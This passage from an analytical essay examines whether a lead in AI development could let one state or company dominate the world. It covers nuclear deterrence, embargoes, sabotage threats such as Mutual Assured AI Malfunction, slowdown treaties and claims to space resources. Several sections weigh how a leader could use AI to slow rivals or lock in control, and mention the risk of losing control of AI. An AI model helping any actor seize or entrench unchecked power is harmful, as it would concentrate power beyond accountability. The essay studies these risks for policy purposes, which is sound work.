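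Rivals could get less warning if a country suddenly became better at finding their weapons. Winter-Levy points out that they would see a country filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence, but might not notice that its AI had become better at analysing data it already collected. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better than people commonly realise, partly because the submarines had to pass through a few narrow stretches of sea. Even so, the Navy never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

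AI might also make weapons easier to hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that the researcher Edward Geist expects AI to improve military deception and so help deterrence hold. This seems plausible as long as the defender's AI is nearly as good as the attacker's. Camouflage netting and decoys may fail against an attacker whose AI is decades ahead, though radar still could not penetrate seawater.

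Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff could change their conclusion. The outcome depends on whether the leader can turn better AI into a reliable strike before its rivals adapt. Testing new systems and retraining armed forces usually take much longer than inventing the systems, and a government would be especially careful when a mistake could mean losing several cities. Deterrence is therefore likely to survive a lead of a few months, but its survival is much less certain if the leader stays far ahead for years.

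### The monopoly that America didn't use

Winter-Levy says that American leaders held back during their nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 because they didn't think the public would tolerate a surprise attack, didn't want another war and didn't want the world to see them as aggressors.

They also had less power than the word "monopoly" suggests. The United States had only nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would destroy 30% to 40% of Soviet industry but wouldn't by itself make the country surrender or stop its army from advancing into western Europe. The monopoly didn't even deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin for almost a year from June 1948.

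An AI leader might likewise have a revolutionary technology for years before it had enough weapons to dominate anyone. By then its rivals could have the technology too. But the American case is weaker evidence that a leader would hold back if it could win with few deaths and without a long war, because an attack in 1949 would have killed millions of people and probably started a long war in Europe. Pimpale argues that very accurate weapons with small warheads could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike to tens of thousands, which governments have often accepted in other wars. A government that didn't answer to voters might also be more willing to attack than President Truman's was.

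### Coalitions and embargoes

Countries too weak to stop the leader alone could combine. In 2019, Kokotajlo gave several reasons to doubt that this would work. One was that a coalition sharing its AI research would have to keep its discoveries from the leader, which could otherwise use them in addition to its own. That would be difficult with many members. If 20 organisations each had a 5% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 64%. Kokotajlo thought a coalition could prevent leaks only by concentrating control in a few hands, which its members might not accept.

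He also pointed out that the second- to tenth-strongest states could usually overpower the strongest, but they rarely unite to do so. He expected two or three coalitions of nearly equal strength instead of one alliance against the leader. That outcome would still be multipolar, but with fewer independent powers.

Christiano questioned why a coalition would have to be secretive or hard to form. He expected it to look much like the ordinary world economy, in which companies pay to use each other's technology and nobody has to organise the coalition. Part of his disagreement with Kokotajlo was about where progress comes from. Kokotajlo emphasised rare, talented people talking to each other, while Christiano emphasised computing power, energy, data and other software.

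Automated research would make computing power more important, as Christiano expected. But if companies in the wider economy sell to everyone, the leader can buy from them too. Such an economy can outcompete a secretive company, but to hold back a powerful state, governments would have to stop their companies from trading with it.

Governments might not agree on this quickly enough. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia didn't all fight France at the same time until 1813, more than 20 years after the wars with revolutionary France began. In the earlier example of research speeds that keep accelerating, the combined strength of nine rivals fell from far above the leader's to level with it in a little over five months. An alliance that already existed would have a much better chance than one that had to form during the takeoff.

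An embargo on goods needs fewer members than a research-sharing coalition, because only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Kokotajlo assumes that a small country could outgrow the world only if nobody attacked it or imposed an extremely strong blockade. He adds that even a blockade might fail, depending on how much industry and raw material the country needs to start building robots.

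The effect of an embargo also depends on how quickly the leader could replace foreign chips. Suppose the leader could get no new chips and a third of its existing ones wore out each year, while its rivals' computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year. The rivals' computing power relative to the leader's would then grow about fivefold a year, and a tenfold lead would disappear in about 17 months. If the leader could make its own chips or win a war within a year, the embargo would work too slowly to stop it.

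Such an embargo would be much easier to impose on China than on the United States. The most important suppliers are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which all depend on American protection.

### Threats of sabotage

A rival that can't match the leader might still be able to disrupt it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power would know that if it tried to build superintelligence alone, its rivals would sabotage the project, so none would have much reason to try.

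In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states would make such threats anyway, because a state that alone had superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals, and promises to use it peacefully wouldn't reassure them. If the state lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. The proposal is meant to make the threats more predictable. States would say in advance what would provoke them, begin with mild responses, and eventually let each other inspect their data centres. The clearest provocation would be letting AI run AI research by itself.

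Frontier AI is an easier target than a nuclear arsenal because it depends on huge data centres and fragile supply chains. Even imperfect sabotage could delay the leader enough to erase its head start. If the runner-up is six months behind, a six-month delay to the leader makes them level.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise objections to the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND. One is that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and risk sabotage.

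For example, suppose a project costs $100 billion and would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded. Even if rivals had an 80% chance of stopping it, the expected return would be $200 billion, twice the cost. The threat would deter a state that cared only about this return if the chance of sabotage were above 90%, or if rivals could impose some further penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even if the state went ahead, because protecting the project would take money and slow the project down.

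Rivals would also have to know when to act. They might not see that a company had automated its research, or might mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one and start a needless conflict. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years in most projections. The nine months in *AI 2027* might be enough for a rival that was already watching closely, but not for one that first had to work out what was happening.

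The threat of sabotage also weakens as the leader gets further ahead. Pimpale notes that sabotage has to come early, because a leader with a large enough lead has already trained very capable AI. It can store copies of that AI in several places and use it to help defend itself. Sabotage is therefore better for keeping close rivals level than for bringing down a leader that is already far ahead.

Even a successful threat could be dangerous, because the target might treat an attack on its data centres as the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying the leader. They argue that this danger comes from the race and would exist without their proposal. That is partly right, but treating sabotage as legitimate could also make governments quicker to use it.

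Other RAND researchers want to make coming second less frightening. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasise resilience, drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. If each side expected to survive the other getting AGI first, both would have less reason to race or attack. This would work only if the first mover's advantage really was small enough for the other side to survive.

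### Agreeing on a slower pace

In 2026, slowing AI by agreement gained support inside the industry. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking for the government to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this with other governments. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. He found this encouraging because the companies had previously planned to keep racing.

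*AI 2040*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, recommends a deal between the United States and China. In the scenario, the two countries make their AI research very transparent to each other, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than in an unrestrained race. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, since China might then be more willing to make a deal. President Trump's opposition to slowing down is an obstacle to both regulation and a deal.

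An agreement's effect on a lead would depend on its terms. The table shows where the two sides would stand after a year, ignoring copying. It assumes that the leader is six months ahead and that both sides' software now doubles in efficiency every four months, so the leader's software starts out 2.8 times as efficient as its rival's.

| What happens during the year | Leader's advantage | Time the follower would need to reach the leader's level |
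|---|---|---|
| No agreement, and each side in turn speeds up to one doubling a month | 64 times | 6 months |
| Both slow to one doubling a year | 2.8 times | 18 months |
| Both stop at the leader's present level | None | None |
| Both promise to slow to one doubling a year, but the leader secretly doesn't | 11 times | 3.5 years |

An equal slowdown would keep the leader's advantage from growing explosively but wouldn't remove it. The follower would still have less capable AI and would take longer to catch up. A shared limit would let the follower catch up fully, so the follower should prefer a limit and the leader should prefer an equal slowdown. In practice, slower progress would also give followers more time to copy the leader.

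The last row shows why inspections matter. A leader that cheated for a year while its rival kept its promise would quadruple its advantage. Inspectors would have to notice the cheating within a few months, while the rival could still respond. They could look for large data centres fairly easily, but a better algorithm running on permitted chips would be much harder to detect.

Pimpale doubts that a country with a large lead would sign a treaty that mainly helped its rivals. It might still do so if it feared losing control of its own AI or expected sabotage from its rivals. Both sides have more reason to agree while the gap is only a few months, because neither can be confident of winning the race. As AI progress accelerates without an agreement, the leader could have more and more to lose by signing one.

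## Could a temporary lead become permanent?

An actor that gets far ahead during a takeoff may not keep its lead. If technology has limits, the leader slows down as it approaches them, and followers that are still improving catch up. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson accepts that this would happen even to a country producing 90% of world output. Kokotajlo agrees that other countries would eventually catch up, unless the leader used its advantage to take control of territory on Earth or resources in space.

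### How a lead fades

Suppose AI software can double in efficiency 12 times before it reaches a limit, making it about 4,000 times as efficient. The leader reaches that limit in 18 months, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining gains become harder to find. A follower takes the same path six months later, and neither copies the other.

| Month | Leader's efficiency | Follower's efficiency | Capability ratio |
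|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 9 | 64 | 2 | 32 |
| 12 | 512 | 8 | 64 |
| 15 | 2,048 | 64 | 32 |
| 18 | 4,096 | 512 | 8 |
| 21 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 2 |
| 24 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 |

The leader's advantage peaks in month 12, while its software is still improving quickly. By the time it has the best software anyone can make, its advantage has fallen from 64 times to eight times. A leader that waited until month 18 to act would miss its best opportunity, although it would still be six months ahead.

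Physical technology could follow a similar path over a longer period. Once every country had equally good robots and factories, each one's output would depend mainly on how much land, energy and material it controlled. A country with a quarter of the world's resources might produce 90% of world output while its technology was better, then fall back to about a quarter. To stay dominant, it would have to gain a larger share of the resources or stop its rivals from catching up.

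### Claiming resources in space

A country could gain resources without taking them from anyone, because nobody owns most of what is in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson estimates that capturing all the energy the sun emits could raise output a billionfold, if raw materials didn't run short. An economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach the Earth's limits in about ten years and use all the sun's energy about 35 years after that.

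The first of Davidson's two claims about these resources is that a leader could use them to preserve its existing share of world output. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output and claims 90% of the solar system's energy and materials. Its rivals later develop equally good technology, but they have only a tenth of the resources to use it on. The leader keeps its 90% share even if it controls only a quarter of the resources on Earth, because Earth's resources are a tiny fraction of the solar system's.

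This also limits what nuclear weapons can protect. In his reply to Winter-Levy, Davidson pointed out that Russia and North Korea might keep their territory but end up with a tiny fraction of everything humanity owned. He conceded that this doesn't quite meet his definition of a decisive strategic advantage, since the leader still couldn't force them to obey, though the leader would control most of the long-run future.

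In the discussion of Forethought's essay, Davidson suggested that countries behind the leader could spend what they earned from trading with it on AI and spacecraft. Kokotajlo doubted that the leader would sell them anything they could use to compete for the stars. If he is right, their wealth would do little to help them compete unless they had another supplier.

This assumes that industry can build copies of itself in space, which nobody has come close to doing. It also assumes that the leader stays ahead long enough to establish its claims. A lead of six months might be too short even to get the first factories running.

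### Could the first to arrive take nearly everything?

Davidson's second claim, which he is much less sure of, is that a leader might enlarge its share by going into space. A country with 60% of world output might build only 60% of the spacecraft and claim only 60% of the resources. Its rivals would also have a strong reason to keep up, because they could foresee what would happen if they didn't. To turn 60% into 99%, the leader would need a winner-takes-all dynamic, in which being slightly ahead brings a disproportionate share of the resources.

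A temporary lead could become permanent if industry can copy itself. Suppose two countries send equally large robot factories into space, one six months after the other. The factories copy themselves at the same rate until nothing is left to claim. If each country keeps what it claimed, the one that started first will permanently hold more.

| Doubling time in space | First country's final share | Starting investment the second would need to draw level |
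|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 59% | 1.4 times the first country's |
| 3 months | 80% | 4 times |
| 1 month | 98% | 64 times |

The second country never catches up, because the expansion ends when the resources run out, not when the technology stops improving. But a six-month head start secures nearly all the resources only if industry in space doubles about once a month. If it doubles once a year, the second country can make up for its late start by investing 40% more.

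*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for a large first-mover advantage. In its example, an actor mines asteroids, builds solar panels around the sun from the material, and uses their power to mine more asteroids. By the author's rough estimate, a rival that started four years later would have to invest 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion to match an initial $500 million. That implies the required investment doubles about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that started six months late would need to invest only about 1.7 times as much.

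Davidson commented that he couldn't tell whether space gave the first mover a special advantage or this was the same accelerating growth he had described on Earth. He suspected that growth on Earth would produce a decisive advantage before space mattered. Another commenter thought nobody with the necessary technology would wait a year to start, because everyone would know how valuable a year's head start was. The author replied that other countries might be too busy competing on Earth.

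The post also suggests that the first mover could disguise its project as ordinary asteroid mining, though the author gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and even then not for long. One commenter objected that most of the technology doesn't exist yet, and that developing it would take an effort larger than the Apollo programme, which nobody could hide. The commenter also doubted that one actor could dominate permanently, because of radiation and the difficulty of sending power across the solar system.

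A first mover might instead take the best locations. Forethought's *Our research* lists a paper by Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse that calls the capture of scarce assets a "soft lock-out". Koplow (2024) warns that large groups of satellites already crowd popular Earth orbits and leave fewer opportunities for latecomers. Near the sun, however, arriving first may not be enough, because a latecomer with more heat-tolerant panels could place them closer in and shade the first mover's.

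The leader could also try to stop others from leaving the Earth by filling the space around it with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) calculates how much debris this would take. If a rocket can expect C fatal collisions on its way through low orbit, its chance of getting through is

P = e^(−C)

A rocket spends only about eight minutes in the most crowded region, so C is currently about 0.0000005, or one lost launch in two million. Even if runaway collisions between satellites made the region 500,000 times as dangerous, C would be 0.25 and 78% of launches would succeed.

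Forethought estimates that a leader trying to blockade space would need about a million tons of debris to make conventional launches unfeasible, nearly 70 times the mass of everything now in orbit. That estimate assumes fragments of the size and at the altitudes most dangerous to rockets. Small fragments fall back to Earth, so the leader would have to keep replacing them, and its rivals could add shielding to their rockets. Forethought is somewhat more worried about an actor that first builds a self-sustaining settlement beyond the Earth and then spreads debris behind it.

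So Davidson's first claim is easier to defend than his second. It requires only that the leader is already dominant when the expansion begins and that others can't later overturn the leader's claims. The second also requires very fast growth in space or an effective way to keep others out.

### Slowing rivals down

Kokotajlo expects the leader to try to stop its rivals from catching up. He imagines the first group to develop superintelligence calculating that a rival will have similar AI in six months, after which the group would have to share power over the world. The group would therefore look for ways to slow the rival down, perhaps with new weapons or political manoeuvres that its AI could devise within three months. He expects it to find something fairly effective, because no one else would have AI nearly as good.

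Suppose that, in the earlier example, the leader halts its rival's progress for six months, starting in month 12. The rival's software stays at 8 while the leader's rises to 4,096, so the leader's advantage reaches 512 times instead of peaking at 64. If the rival then resumes its old path, it catches up in month 30 instead of month 24. One act of sabotage therefore wouldn't make the lead permanent, but it would give the leader a larger advantage and more time to prepare further sabotage.

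Davidson asked whether Kokotajlo expected the same of an American company with a lead of three to six months. Kokotajlo found it plausible but had several doubts. The victims might detect a cyberattack, which would be plainly illegal. Political manoeuvres take time, and new laws are hard to pass. Governments also tend to oppose private monopolies on critical technology, so a government that worked with the leading company would probably want several companies involved. It might even take power away from the leading company's managers.

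Kokotajlo answered that companies often break the law when they think they can get away with it. In politics, much again depends on how good AI becomes at strategy and persuasion, and there is no evidence yet about AI as capable as he has in mind.

Davidson's doubts about legality apply less to a state that attacks a foreign rival. One precedent is the Stuxnet computer worm, which is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. This fits the idea that sabotage delays a rival, though a delay of months matters much more in a fast takeoff than it did to Iran. A nuclear-armed rival could also threaten to retaliate.

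### Would the leader's claims last?

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming sovereignty over any part of space. But it has no court or police force of its own, and a country can withdraw with a year's notice. The treaty also leaves unclear what users of space may keep. American law lets companies own what they mine from asteroids, and Japanese and American missions have brought asteroid material home with little objection. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* concludes that capturing most of the sun's energy would be legal today. That reading could be challenged, since nobody has tested the treaty against anything on that scale.

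Newer rules may even help whoever arrives first. According to *Who Owns Outer Space?*, the Artemis Accords, a US-led framework for activity in space, propose "safety zones" around mining operations. A small zone could prevent accidents, but thousands could work like property claims.

Governments could agree on stricter rules before anyone has much to lose. *How to make the future better* suggests agreements that would take effect only under certain conditions, for example once the space economy had grown to 1% of the size of the Earth's. This might be easier to negotiate than an immediate ban. But governments might then have little time to enforce the agreement before the space economy was as large as the Earth's. That would take less than seven years if the space economy doubled every year relative to the Earth's, and less than seven months if it doubled every month.

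The leader could give its rivals a great deal and still stay far ahead. If it let them have a tenth of the sun's energy, they would have around 100 million times as much as they could ever collect on Earth, and the leader would still have nine times as much as they did. Before anyone knows who will lead, each side might prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on getting everything. But the winner could break its promise to share once nobody could punish it. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that competition over space could increase the risk of war between great powers, which gives both sides another reason to agree early on how to share it.

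A dominant country could also split. One reader of Davidson's essay argued that a government can restrain its richest citizens only because it draws power from the rest of the population. If AI and robots made the population unnecessary, the owners of those AI systems and robots might break away or push everyone else out. That could end the country's dominance or leave an even smaller group in charge.

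In the past, even very stable regimes changed as rulers died and their successors wanted different things. AI might remove this source of change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argue that AGI would make it possible to record a set of goals precisely and build institutions that would pursue them for millions of years or more. That doesn't mean anyone would choose to do this. The same kind of institution could preserve an agreement to share outer space as easily as one actor's rule.

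Finally, the leader might decide not to use its advantage. Davidson thinks many Americans would object to shutting other democracies out of trade, but claiming empty space might trouble them less, because nobody would lose anything they already had. Restraint would also have to last as long as the lead did. In the software example, the leader has at least an eightfold advantage for only a year, so a cautious government could miss the opportunity by taking too long to decide. During a ten-year lead, the United States would hold at least two presidential elections, and each new president could reverse the decision.
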